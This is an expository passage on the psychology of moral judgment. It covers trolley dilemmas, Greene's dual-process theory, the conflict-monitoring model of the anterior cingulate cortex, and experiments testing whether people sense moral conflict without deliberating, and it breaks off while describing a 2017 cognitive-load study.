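# Conflict detection and the shift from intuitive to deliberative moral judgment

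## Moral dilemmas and the theory of two kinds of moral thinking

In the psychology of moral judgment, conflict detection means registering that two answers to a moral question compete. Psychologists study it because people answer some moral questions immediately but stop to think about others, and a sense of conflict is an obvious possible reason they stop. Most of the evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, invented cases in which someone can save several people only if another person dies. The best known involve a runaway trolley.

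In the switch case, a trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can hit a switch that turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to a large stranger. The only way to save the five is to push the stranger in front of the trolley, which will stop it and kill him. The bystander's own jump would not stop it. Most people approve of hitting the switch, but in most studies most people disapprove of pushing, although in both cases one person dies and five are saved.

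In 1976, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson posed the problem with a different pair of cases. She asked why a trolley driver may turn his trolley onto one person to save five, when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy person whose organs would save five patients. The course notes *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* reproduce her wording.

In all 42 countries surveyed by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), more people endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case than in the footbridge case. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case, so a slight majority accepted pushing. However, the visitors chose to take part, and the researchers estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. They also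 point to data in which acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over recent decades. The ordering of the two cases therefore looks solid, but whether most people refuse to push depends a good deal on who is answering.

One old proposal is that the cases differ because pushing uses the stranger as a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the person on the side track merely happens to be in the way. A variant called the loop case challenges this proposal. In it, the side track curves back to the main line, so the trolley would reach the five anyway if the one person's body did not stop it. Diverting the trolley therefore uses that person as a means, yet an average of 72% of respondents in the survey by Awad and colleagues endorsed it.

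Physical directness matters as well. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene describe an experiment in which 59% of people approved of using a switch to drop the man through a trap door onto the track, while 31% approved of pushing him by hand. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) reports an effect of such "personal force" in every cultural cluster sampled. It is hard to state a moral principle that would justify giving so much weight to the use of one's hands. People reach these verdicts easily but justify them badly, so some psychologists looked for an explanation in the kind of thinking each case triggers.

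### Two kinds of thinking and two kinds of answer

An intuition, in this literature, is a response that comes to mind quickly and with little use of working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they work on it. Deliberation is slower, effortful thinking that uses working memory. Psychologists often call these two kinds of thinking System 1 and System 2. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who helped to spread the names, used "system" only as a label for processes that differ in speed, controllability and content, not for separate parts of the brain.

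The utilitarian response is to accept a harm that prevents a greater one, by hitting the switch or pushing the man, and the deontological response is to refuse to do the harm, whatever it would prevent. Both terms come from moral philosophy. Utilitarianism is the view that people should do whatever brings about the most well-being overall, while deontology is a family of views on which rights and duties limit what anyone may do for the sake of good results.

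In what follows, though, the words refer only to the answers people give. A person can say "push" out of indifference to the stranger, without holding any theory about the general good. Caviola and Greene note that patients with one form of psychopathy give more utilitarian responses than other people. Likewise, someone can refuse to push out of squeamishness or fear of blame, without thinking of the stranger's rights.

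Greene calls a judgment "characteristically" utilitarian if it favours the sort of conclusion that utilitarians typically reach. But Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, whom *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* quotes, hold that no one should call a judgment utilitarian without first showing that it is sensitive to consequences, or deontological without showing that it is sensitive to moral norms. A single yes or no to the footbridge case doesn't show either kind of sensitivity.

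### Greene's dual-process theory

Joshua Greene proposed that the two answers come from two different processes. Older theories of moral development had put controlled reasoning at the centre of moral judgment, and newer work had put emotion there. Greene wanted to include both. In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, he argues that the thought of pushing a man off the footbridge to his death sets off an automatic negative emotional response, which favours "no", while controlled reasoning about costs and benefits favours saving the five. The two compete, and the emotional response usually prevails, so people who approve of pushing have to override it. The thought of hitting a switch arouses much less feeling, so the cost-benefit reasoning meets little resistance and most people say yes.

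The theory readily suggests that the "do not harm" answer comes first, and that the "greater good" answer appears only if the person stops to think and overrules the first. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys call this the corrective assumption in *The intuitive greater good* (2019), because it holds that deliberation corrects an intuition. This assumption goes beyond the claim that there are two processes, since two different processes could produce their answers equally fast. Greene later kept the two processes but gave up the idea that one of them has a head start.

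The theory's first evidence came from brain scans. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Greene and four colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates activity in different parts of the brain from changes in blood flow. Such data are too noisy for a comparison of just two dilemmas, so the researchers needed one whole set of cases resembling footbridge and another resembling switch. That forced them to guess which features mattered. They counted a moral dilemma as "personal" if the proposed action

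- could reasonably be expected to lead to serious bodily harm,
- would harm a particular person or the members of a particular group, and
- would do more than deflect an existing threat onto someone else.

All other moral dilemmas were "impersonal". The last criterion reflects a difference in agency. Someone who diverts a trolley redirects a harm they did not create, which the paper compares to editing rather than authoring. The personal dilemmas included taking one person's organs to save five others and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal ones included keeping the money from a lost wallet and voting for a policy likely to cause more deaths than its alternatives. A third set had no moral content and asked, for instance, whether to travel by bus or by train.

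The study used 60 dilemmas and included two experiments with nine undergraduates in each. The students read each dilemma in the scanner and pressed a button to judge the action "appropriate" or "inappropriate". They had at most 46 seconds to read and answer each one.

Personal dilemmas produced more activity than either of the other sets in three regions that earlier studies had linked to emotion: the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus. They produced less activity in areas associated with working memory, though the second experiment reproduced this in the parietal lobe but not in the frontal area. In several of the regions, impersonal moral dilemmas produced activity similar to that produced by nonmoral questions, such as those about buses and trains.

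The second experiment also measured how long people took to answer. In personal dilemmas, students who judged the harmful action appropriate took longer than those who judged it inappropriate. The difference was not significant in the other two sets. The researchers had predicted this pattern and compared it to the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the green ink of the word "red" because reading the word interferes. Similarly, people who judged the harmful action appropriate would be slower because they were answering against an emotional pull.

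Not all of this has held up. Greene grants that the sample was tiny and that each set mixed different kinds of dilemmas. He has also reinterpreted the scans. The regions that responded to personal dilemmas belong to what is now called the default mode network, which is active when people remember, plan or imagine things that are not in front of them. Greene now thinks that personal dilemmas engage this network because people imagine them so vividly. That vividness may accompany strong emotion, but the brain activity is not the emotion itself.

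The reaction-time evidence held up less well. McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie reanalysed it and found that the effect came from a few dilemmas in which the personal harm had no compelling justification. Nearly everyone quickly rejected the harm in these dilemmas, which lowered the average time for "inappropriate" responses. In dilemmas with a real conflict, such as footbridge, approving took no longer than refusing. Greene (2009) fully accepted the correction in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*. The correction removed the study's only behavioural sign of one answer overriding another, which was the slower "appropriate" responses.

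Greene argued that the theory does not need the personal/impersonal distinction, because the two answers could still come from different processes, whatever makes footbridge feel worse than switch. He also had newer evidence from a 2008 experiment, in which he and his colleagues gave people a second task while they judged high-conflict dilemmas. The extra task slowed utilitarian judgments but not deontological ones, as expected if only utilitarian judgments relied on controlled thinking. An earlier imaging study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), had already linked difficult personal dilemmas to brain regions associated with cognitive control.

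But in the 2008 data, people who often gave utilitarian answers gave them faster than their other answers when there was no second task. A simple account in which everyone starts from "do not harm" and some people then reason their way out of it does not predict this. Greene suggested that some further process speeds these people up and left the matter to later research.

### What does a person who refuses notice?

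Psychologists distinguish three architectures for the two competing processes, based on when each process starts. The architectures differ most clearly on whether a person who refuses the sacrifice ever noticed a reason to make it.

In a serial architecture, intuition works alone at first. Deliberation may follow, but it takes effort, and people avoid effort when they can. Weighing five lives against one is assumed to require deliberation, and someone who refuses to push one person to save five has stopped before reaching that stage. They therefore never register the five lives as a reason to push, and feel no conflict. The corrective model fits most naturally with this architecture.

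In a parallel architecture, intuitive and deliberative thinking start together on every dilemma. On this account, someone who refuses to sacrifice one person to save five has deliberated enough to see the case for saving the five, but not enough for that case to prevail. Deliberation is therefore what makes the refuser feel a conflict.

Unlike the other two, the hybrid architecture does not assume that people must deliberate to see the utilitarian side, since they can quickly recognize that five is more than one. If both answers come to mind intuitively, someone who refuses to sacrifice one person to save five feels the two intuitions conflict before deliberating.

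Researchers can test these differences by comparing a conflict dilemma (kill one to save five?) with a matched no-conflict dilemma that reverses the numbers (kill five to save one?), so that both the harm and the numbers favour refusing. If the serial architecture is right, people who refuse should be equally quick and confident in both dilemmas, since they notice only the harm. Under the parallel and hybrid architectures, they should be slower or less confident in the conflict dilemma.

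Researchers have to interfere with deliberation to tell the parallel architecture from the hybrid one. They do this with cognitive load, a second task that occupies working memory, such as remembering a pattern of dots. Under load, people's extra doubt should shrink or vanish if they need deliberation to notice the conflict, but persist if the conflict is between two intuitions.

The three architectures also differ in what could start deliberation. If noticing a moral conflict requires deliberation, as in the serial architecture, then something other than the conflict must start it. In the parallel architecture, deliberation is always running, so nothing needs to start it, but even trivial questions take some effort. Only in the hybrid architecture can the conflict come first and deliberation follow.

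Moral philosophers had reason to look for a trigger for deliberation well before psychologists began testing for one. R. M. Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, argued that people need fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, trained into them until they feel like second nature, because daily life often leaves no time to reason and people easily bend their reasoning to suit themselves. When two of these principles require incompatible acts, "it is time to call in reason", by which Hare meant a slower, critical kind of thinking that looks for what is best overall for everyone affected. A good agent therefore mostly follows intuition but needs some way of telling when to reason. Conflict between principles cannot be the only signal, since Hare allowed that a simple principle may give the wrong answer in an unusual case without clashing with any other. He offered no rule for when to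 switch, because he thought this depends on how far each of us can trust our own thinking and character at the time, and he did not regard it as a philosophical question.

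## Conflict monitoring and the anterior cingulate cortex

Hare left it to each person to judge when to stop relying on intuition. Psychologists studying much simpler tasks had a similar gap in their theories. They had detailed models of cognitive control, the ability to keep attention and action on a chosen task despite distraction and habit, but could hardly explain how the brain detects that a task needs it. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) complained in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* that without such an explanation, control remains a homunculus, a little person in the head who "just knows" when to step in. They wanted a mechanism that was simple enough to simulate on a computer and could explain what engages control, what adjusts it during a task, and what lets it fade once the task becomes routine.

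Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, measures conflict between processes that run at the same time in the brain. They called this function conflict monitoring. Such processes can interfere with each other. For example, people who type from dictation while reading another text aloud slow down, and they sometimes type a word they should have spoken. By their reasoning, one function of control is to prevent such conflicts, so a conflict is a sign that there was too little control, and a measure of conflict could serve as the cue for more.

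### Measuring conflict in the Stroop task

The standard illustration is the colour-naming Stroop task. The computer model works as follows.

1. The word "red" in green ink feeds two pathways. The word pathway activates the answer "red", and the colour pathway activates the answer "green".
2. Each answer has its own response unit. The response units inhibit each other, so one of them eventually wins.
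3. An extra unit, which stands for the ACC, becomes as active as the conflict between the response units is strong.
4. High conflict strengthens a unit that represents the instruction "name the colour". That unit boosts the colour pathway, so the word interferes less from then on.

People have far more practice at reading than at naming colours, so the model has stronger connections for reading. Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, a program that reruns the simulation, sets the strength of the connections to the response units at 2.5 from the word pathway and 1.5 from the colour pathway. Without the instruction unit, the model would read the word.

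The third step needs a number for conflict. Botvinick and colleagues used a quantity called energy, which John Hopfield had defined for neural networks in 1982. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007), in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, write it as

E = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two units and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. Inhibitory connections have negative strengths, so the minus sign makes E positive when two units that inhibit each other are both active. If every such connection has a strength of −1 and each pair counts once, the conflict between two responses is simply the product of their activations, a₁ × a₂. Three cases show how it behaves:

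- Two strong responses: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- One strong and one weak response: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
- Two weak responses: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Stronger inhibition would multiply all three results by the same factor and leave their order alone.

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued around 1960 that any measure of conflict should rise with the number of competing responses and how active they are, and should peak when they are equally active. Energy meets all three conditions. If two responses share a total activation of 1, an even split gives an energy of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a split of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.09. Adding a third response at 0.5 to the even split creates two more competing pairs and raises the energy to 0.75.

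Conflict in this sense differs from indecision. Someone weakly and equally drawn to both options in a moral dilemma is completely undecided, but their measured conflict is close to zero, while someone strongly drawn to both scores high. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, would give two responses at 0.1 the same score as two at 0.9, because it depends only on how evenly the activation is divided. Berlyne therefore multiplied entropy by the average activation.

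For the fourth step, Blais and colleagues give the rule

C(t + 1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)[αE(t) + β]

Here C(t) is the level of control on trial t and E(t) is the conflict at the end of that trial. The constants α and β only rescale the conflict. The important constant is λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much control depends on its own past level. When λ is 0.5, the conflict on the latest trial has half the weight, and Botvinick and colleagues used this value to reproduce the effect of the trial just before. When λ is 0.95, the latest conflict has a twentieth of the weight, and control follows the average of a long run of trials. They used this value to reproduce the well-known finding that the word interferes less when mismatches between word and ink are common in the whole list.

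Under this rule, conflict on one trial raises control on the next, which suits a task with hundreds of similar trials. The rule does not cover a single decision, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge. The person has no next trial, so conflict can make them think harder only if it affects the same decision that produced it.

It also leaves open how widely the extra control spreads. Larry Jacoby and colleagues had found that words interfere less if they usually appear in a mismatching colour, even when half of all trials in the list match. Blais and colleagues could not reproduce this with a model that adjusted control for the whole colour pathway. Its Stroop effect was about 164 processing cycles both for words that usually matched their colour and for words that usually did not. When they adjusted control for each colour separately, the effect was 191.5 cycles for the usually matching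 words and 161.3 for the others. Conflict in the Stroop task may therefore make people more careful about particular items without making them more careful in general. If moral conflict works similarly, a person who has agonised over one sort of dilemma may not become more reflective about others.

### Why the anterior cingulate cortex

Botvinick and colleagues chose the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) as the site of conflict monitoring because brain imaging had found it active in an odd mix of tasks that seemed to have conflict in common. Many of these tasks require people to override a habit. The ACC is more active when a color word does not match its ink color in the Stroop task, when people must raise the finger opposite the one an experimenter touches, and when they must hold back a button press they have been repeating.

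In other tasks, the conflict comes from having too many acceptable answers rather than from a habit that must be overridden. For example, the ACC is more active when people think of a verb that goes with a noun than when they just repeat the noun. The extra activity was no longer detectable after people had gone through the same nouns several times, but it returned with a new list. The ACC is also more active when people choose a verb weakly linked to the noun, such as "hear" for "bell", than when they choose a strongly linked one, such as "ring".

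Errors produce a related signal, the error-related negativity. This brief voltage change, measured by electrodes on the scalp, peaks 100 to 150 milliseconds after the muscles begin the wrong response and probably originates in the ACC. Hasty errors often happen before a person has finished processing what is on the screen. The processing continues, and the right response becomes active while the hand is still making the wrong one. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004) note that people often correct an error immediately, even when experimenters have told them not to. When people had to wait two seconds before answering, their errors produced no such signal, presumably because the competition between the two responses was over by then.

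The theory also predicts that the ACC should be most active when people are not concentrating hard on the ink colour, because the word then interferes more. If the ACC itself exerted control, it should instead be most active when they are concentrating hard. Cameron Carter and colleagues tested this by varying how often the word and the ink colour mismatched. Frequent mismatches keep people focused on the colour, and each mismatch produced less ACC activity when mismatches were frequent than when they were rare.

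### Greene's test with moral dilemmas

Jonathan Cohen, who helped develop the conflict monitoring theory, also co-wrote *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, the 2004 imaging study led by Greene. If Greene's earlier comparison of personal dilemmas with the Stroop task was apt, the same brain regions should respond to both.

Greene and his colleagues used response time to separate personal dilemmas that involve a real conflict from those that don't, and called the slow ones difficult. The best known of the difficult dilemmas is the crying-baby case. In the version Greene gave to the Harvard Gazette (2007), enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of people in hiding if a baby's crying gives them away. The parent can stop the noise only by covering the baby's mouth, which will smother it. When Greene asks whether this is acceptable, some people answer "I guess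 so" and others say no. In an easy case, a teenage mother wants to kill her unwanted newborn. The harm is of the same kind, but there is no comparably strong reason for it, and people reject it quickly.

The difficult dilemmas produced more activity in the ACC and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), a region on the outer side of the frontal lobes that other studies had linked to abstract reasoning and cognitive control. In Greene's interpretation, the ACC responds to the conflict between the horror of smothering a baby and the case for saving everyone else, and the DLPFC supports the reasoning that can resolve it.

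In a second comparison, several frontal and parietal regions were more active on trials where people gave the utilitarian answer. Guy Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, a philosopher's critique of Greene's theory, writes that these answers went with more activity in the DLPFC and the dorsal (upper) part of the ACC than deontological answers to the same sort of dilemma. He also mentions the insula, where Greene's team thought activity might reflect repugnance at the sacrifice. The study therefore linked the utilitarian answer to greater control, as the theory required, and possibly also to lingering repugnance.

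### What an active ACC can tell us

The first comparison is confounded by response time, because the difficult dilemmas were defined as the slow ones. Any brain process that lasts as long as a person is thinking would show up more strongly in the slow cases, whether it detects conflict, holds the story in mind or sustains attention. The Stroop experiment by Carter and colleagues has the same problem, since people were also slower to respond to mismatches when they were rare.

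Many different tasks engage the ACC. Botvinick and colleagues list studies of language, memory, imagery, movement and the detection of targets on a screen, and they find a plausible conflict in nearly all of them, sometimes with effort. In one study, people listened to lists of 2 to 13 words and repeated them, and ACC activity rose with the length of the list. The researchers suggest that longer lists cause more errors, more competition when people retrieve the words, or more interference between words held in working memory. All of these could be true, but when conflict can be found in so many tasks, it is hard to refute the theory by finding another task that activates the ACC. They also treat conflict as only one of several events that trigger an ACC response, all of them signs that a person should adjust their attention. Greene made a similar point to the Harvard Gazette, saying that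 the region reacts to competing responses "not just in a moral context".

ACC activity alone is therefore weak evidence of moral conflict. It is stronger evidence when there is an independent reason to expect conflict, as in the crying-baby case, where people disagree and take a long time to answer. But then much of the evidence for conflict comes from behaviour, and the scan adds less than it first seems to.

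To establish that the ACC also starts deliberation, researchers would have to show that it responds before deliberation begins and that people deliberate less when something disrupts it. Comparing brain scans from difficult and easy dilemmas does not show either. Functional MRI is also slow. The scanner in Kahane's own imaging study took one picture of the brain every 2.38 seconds, while the error signal peaks within about 150 milliseconds. If the ACC responded to a conflict and the DLPFC followed half a second later, both responses would appear in the same picture.

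The comparison with the Stroop task is also inexact. In the Stroop task, the experimenter has told people to name the colour, and the model has a unit for that instruction, so extra control strengthens the processing of the colour relative to the word. In the crying-baby case, nobody has told the parent whether to attend to the lives saved or to the prohibition on killing. A monitor could register that the two answers clash, but a high reading would not favour either of them, so something else would have to determine which one the extra control strengthens.

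### Is control worth the effort?

Two authors of the conflict-monitoring theory later proposed a broader role for the region. In *The expected value of control* (2013), Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen argue that the dorsal ACC estimates whether control would be worth its cost. Effort is unpleasant and takes capacity away from other things, so more control is not always better. For each possible amount and kind of control, the expected value is

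EVC = Σ [probability of an outcome, given that control × value of the outcome] − cost of the control

and the brain should choose the control for which this is highest. Conflict still matters, because it often means that control would improve the result. But it is now one input among several, next to what is at stake and how tiring the effort would be.

A made-up example shows how the two accounts differ. Suppose another minute of thought would raise a person's chance of reaching an answer they can defend from 0.6 to 0.8, and such an answer is worth 10 units to them. The expected gain is 2 units, so the extra minute is worthwhile if the downside of the effort is smaller than that. Now suppose the person is just as torn but feels sure that another minute would change nothing. The expected gain is then zero, so they should stop. A pure conflict monitor would signal a need for more control in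 both cases, because the conflict is equally high.

The 2004 results fit both accounts, because a difficult dilemma contains more conflict than an easy one and further thought about it might also help. To separate the accounts, an experiment would have to change what people gain from thinking while holding conflict constant, for instance by telling some participants beforehand that they will have to defend their answers to others. The ACC should be more active in those participants if it estimates the value of control, but not if it measures only conflict.

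The broader account also seems closer to what Hare had in mind, since people who cannot trust their own thinking have less to gain from thinking more. But it is even harder to test as an explanation of particular scans, because a researcher must know how much each participant cares about the answer and how much they dislike the effort.

### Counterintuitive answers of both kinds

In the 2004 study's dilemmas, the utilitarian answer was usually the one most people find counterintuitive. The extra brain activity could therefore have come from going against an intuition rather than from giving a utilitarian answer. Kahane, Wiech and colleagues (2012) aimed to separate these two explanations in *The neural basis of intuitive and counterintuitive moral judgment*.

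Eighteen judges gave their unreflective response to a range of dilemmas. In 8 of these, at least 12 judges chose the deontological answer. Most of the 8 involved serious harm, and 5 came from Greene's earlier studies. In 10 others, at least 12 judges chose the utilitarian answer. These mostly set a better outcome against a milder duty, such as the duty not to lie. Most people find it obvious that one may lie to prevent a murder, although Kant denied it, so the deontological answer is counterintuitive in this case.

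Sixteen other people then answered all the dilemmas in a scanner and rated how difficult each one was. They showed more activity in the rostral ACC, the front part of the region, when they gave counterintuitive answers, whether utilitarian or deontological, and they rated those answers as more difficult. Utilitarian answers overall were not associated with significantly more activity in any area. The DLPFC and parietal areas that Greene's team had reported were no more active for them, even in the dilemmas about serious harm. Deontological answers were associated with more activity in the posterior cingulate cortex and the right temporo-parietal junction, which other studies had linked to thinking about oneself and about other minds.

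This finding weakens a simple reading of the 2004 results, in which the ACC responds because utilitarian reasoning is overcoming a moral emotion. People who refuse to tell a life-saving lie show a similar response. Longer response times also cannot explain the extra ACC activity for counterintuitive answers, because those answers took no longer than intuitive ones.

For the same reason, though, the study offers little sign that conflict led to deliberation. Participants who went against the common intuition found the choice harder, but they weren't slower and their DLPFC was no more active. Participants did take longer, and their right DLPFC was more active, on dilemmas in which the deontological answer is intuitive, whichever answer they gave. Perhaps a choice about serious harm makes nearly everyone think harder, including those who refuse to cause it. With only 16 participants, however,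 the study could easily have missed differences between answers.

Joseph Paxton, Tommaso Bruni and Joshua Greene published an empirical reply asking whether the supposedly counterintuitive deontological answers are counterintuitive at all. The classification leaves room for doubt because an answer counted as intuitive if 12 of 18 judges gave it, so as many as 6 may have found the opposite answer immediately compelling. A participant who refuses to lie might share that minority's intuition, with an unusually strong aversion to lying and no opposing intuition to overcome. The refusal would then be as automatic as Greene's theory says deontological answers are. Kahane also considers this possibility, but participants rated such refusals as more difficult than the utilitarian answer to the same dilemmas, which would be odd if the people refusing had no opposing intuition.

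Greene told Kahane privately that he had meant the theory as the more general claim about intuitive and counterintuitive judgments. Kahane replies that nobody had presented or understood it that way, and that the general claim is close to a truism, since going against a strong intuition obviously takes some effort.

The activity was in the rostral ACC, whereas controlled thinking usually engages a more dorsal part. Other studies have linked the rostral part to emotional conflict, but also to guilt, weighing costs and benefits, and thinking about how other people see us. Someone who gives an unpopular answer to a moral question has reason for all of these. The activity may therefore reflect a conflict between two responses, which could prompt deliberation about the dilemma, or discomfort with an answer already chosen, which comes too late to do so.

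*Cold or calculating* (Wiech, Kahane and colleagues, 2012), a second paper by the same team, looked at differences between people. Those who scored higher on psychoticism, a personality trait that includes weak emotion and little concern for others, showed less activity in this area when they gave counterintuitive utilitarian answers. Activity showed no such link with how much people enjoy complex thinking. This fits the product formula, because if the thought of harming someone arouses hardly any aversion, one of the two activations is near zero, and so is the conflict, however clearly the person sees the case for saving more lives. Low ACC activity during a utilitarian answer might then mean that the person never felt inclined to give the other answer.

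### What happens after conflict

Even if the ACC does register moral conflict, it is unclear what the extra control does. On the Stroop analogy, people treat their reluctance to push the man as a distraction and suppress it. Kahane thinks this misdescribes most of those who accept the sacrifice. When a survey offers both options, they nearly always call pushing permissible rather than required, which would be strange if they saw no genuine reason against it. Other studies have found that utilitarian answers are associated with guilt and followed by a strong bodily reaction, whereas people don't feel guilty about ignoring the word in a Stroop task. Kahane suggests that people recognise two real duties, to save lives and not to kill, and that the effort goes into deciding which is weightier in the particular case. The scans cannot distinguish suppression from weighing, since both would begin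 with a conflict and take effort.

Kahane also warns that even if counterintuitive answers usually involve controlled thinking, it doesn't follow that controlled thinking usually leads to them. Suppose 100 people consider the footbridge case. Forty of them deliberate, of whom 15 decide to push and 25 refuse, while the other 60 refuse at once. Everyone who pushes has deliberated, compared with only 25 of the 85 who refuse, so brain scans would show an association between deliberation and pushing, even though most of the people who deliberated refused.

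Another possibility is that conflict prolongs a single decision process instead of starting a separate kind of thinking. Braem, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Learning how to reason and deciding when to decide*, a comment on a theory by De Neys, describe a decision as a gradual accumulation of evidence. Support for each option builds unevenly, with some random variation, until one option reaches a boundary and is chosen. Someone choosing between a plane and a train may have a habit that favours the plane and a concern for the environment that favours the train. Both influence the decision from the start, but the habit's influence grows faster. If the boundary is low, the person books the flight before the environmental concern has much effect. Conflict can raise the boundary, which gives that concern more time to influence the choice.

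On this account, the extra control affects the decision already under way, which the trial-by-trial rule for the Stroop task did not allow. A person who hesitates over the footbridge dilemma may be continuing the same process for longer rather than switching from intuition to a different system. Braem and colleagues add that people learn from experience how strong a conflict should be before they slow down, and how much to slow down. Someone whose second thoughts have seldom changed anything might then stop having them, even when the conflict is just as strong.

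## Evidence that people sense moral conflict without deliberating

Brain scans could not show whether people who refuse to push the man off the footbridge notice the case for pushing him. Psychologists have learned more from a method borrowed from research on logic puzzles. They give people one problem in which two answers compete and a nearly identical one in which everything favours the same answer. They then compare how long people take and how sure they are. If people are slower or less sure when the answers compete, they have registered the conflict in some form, even if they can't say what bothers them.

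### Doubt in logic puzzles

One such puzzle describes Jo, who is 23, is finishing a degree in engineering, and likes to go out on Friday nights to listen to loud music and drink beer. A psychologist drew this description at random from a sample of 995 women and 5 men. Is Jo more likely to be a man or a woman? Most people say "a man" because the description fits their stereotype, although the sample contains 199 women for every man. The control version swaps the numbers, so the stereotype and the sample both point to "a man".

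Some psychologists thought that people who get this wrong never notice that the numbers count against their answer. Others thought they notice but cannot resist the stereotype. When researchers asked people to think aloud, those who answered "a man" hardly ever mentioned the numbers, which seemed to support the first view.

In *Biased but in Doubt*, De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) gave 247 students three conflict problems, in which a stereotype suggested the wrong answer, and three control problems. After each problem, the students rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. They got only 20% of the conflict problems right, against 95% of the control problems, but they were about 10% less confident on the conflict problems. The drop was just as large when the researchers counted only wrong answers. So people who went with the stereotype had some sense that their answer was questionable, although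 they rarely put the reason into words.

The students could have learned to look out for the numbers by solving a series of similar problems. To rule this out, the researchers also compared the students' confidence on only the first problem each one solved. Students who gave the stereotyped answer to a conflict problem were still less confident than students who started with a control problem.

A second experiment, with 147 students, used a puzzle about a dull, punctual man called Bill. Most students thought Bill was more likely to be an accountant who plays in a rock band than to play in a rock band at all. This is impossible, because the people who play in rock bands include all the accountants who do. The students' confidence again fell by about 10%, but the comparison of first problems was just short of statistical significance.

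The same thing happens with the bat-and-ball problem, the best known trick question in this field. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In a control version, a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2, so subtraction gives the right answer. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, found that people who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to a control version.

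This evidence does not show that people know they are wrong. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, which uses the same kind of trick questions, treats people who fall for them as overconfident and attributes this to the appeal of the tempting answer. People can be overconfident and still detect the conflict. For example, someone might be 95% sure of a right answer to the control problem and 85% sure of a wrong answer to the trick question. The drop in confidence shows that they registered the conflict, but they are still far too confident in the wrong answer.

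Besides lower confidence, *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* lists slower answers and greater activity in brain regions that other research has linked to conflict as signs that people detect conflict. In an imaging study by De Neys and others, the anterior cingulate cortex was more active on conflict problems than on control problems, and the difference was just as large when people answered wrongly. The confidence ratings add evidence that the scans could not, because lower confidence is a change in judgment, while a brain region might respond to a conflict without the person's judgment changing.

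### From puzzles to dilemmas

Białek and Terbeck (2016), in *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?*, explain how the method applies to moral judgment. They start with faulty arguments, such as that all famous musicians take drugs because famous musicians and drug users are all creative. Many people accept such a conclusion if they find it believable, even though it doesn't follow, but they are less confident when believability and logic disagree. In a moral dilemma, the aversion to causing harm takes the place of believability, and a rough estimate of the consequences takes the place of logic.

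The analogy is limited because no standard settles the footbridge case the way logic settles whether the conclusion about musicians follows. Lower confidence among people who refuse to push can therefore show only that they sense a reason to push, not that they sense a mistake.

In 2016, Michał Białek and Wim De Neys tested people on two kinds of moral dilemma: conflict dilemmas, where sacrificing a few people would save more, and no-conflict dilemmas, where the sacrifice would kill more people than it saved. People who refused the sacrifice in the conflict dilemmas were slower and less confident on those dilemmas than on the no-conflict ones.

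People who refuse the sacrifice give the clearest comparison, because they answer "no" in both the conflict dilemma and the control dilemma. People who accept it answer "yes" in the conflict dilemma and "no" in the control, so they might feel less sure in the conflict dilemma because agreeing to kill someone is harder than refusing to.

This result counts against a serial model, in which people who refuse to sacrifice someone stop before they weigh the lives this would save. But it doesn't show that they sensed the conflict intuitively, because the experiment didn't prevent them from deliberating.

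### Adding a memory task

In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) therefore repeated the comparison while people kept a pattern of dots in memory, to see whether the extra doubt would remain.

The experiment used four dilemmas. In one, deadly fumes are rising towards a hospital room with five patients, and a watchman can divert them into a room with one. In the others, a person can pull a lever to divert a trolley, steer an airliner out of the path of a missile that will then hit another plane, or use dynamite to remove a tour guide who is stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave. Each participant judged two of the four as conflict dilemmas and two with the numbers reversed. Each trial ran as follows:

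1. The participant read the background to the dilemma.
2. A four-by-four grid appeared. In the high-load group it held five scattered dots and stayed for two seconds. In the low-load group it held four dots in a straight line and stayed for one.
3. The participant read the rest of the dilemma, answered yes or no, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, all while remembering the dots.
4. The participant picked the pattern out of four.

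The pattern appeared in the middle of the story because people could have deliberated while reading if it had come at the end, and might have misunderstood the story if they had read all of it under load. Their answers suggest that they understood the stories well enough. In the first of three studies, people accepted 80% of the sacrifices that saved more lives and only 12% of those that saved fewer.

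Białek and De Neys excluded anyone who had failed the memory task more than once, and anyone in the high-load group who had picked a pattern very different from the correct one, since these people might have ignored the dots. This reduced the first study from 261 people to 191. The results were essentially the same with everyone included, so they did not depend on selecting people with good memories, who might have been able to deliberate despite the dots.

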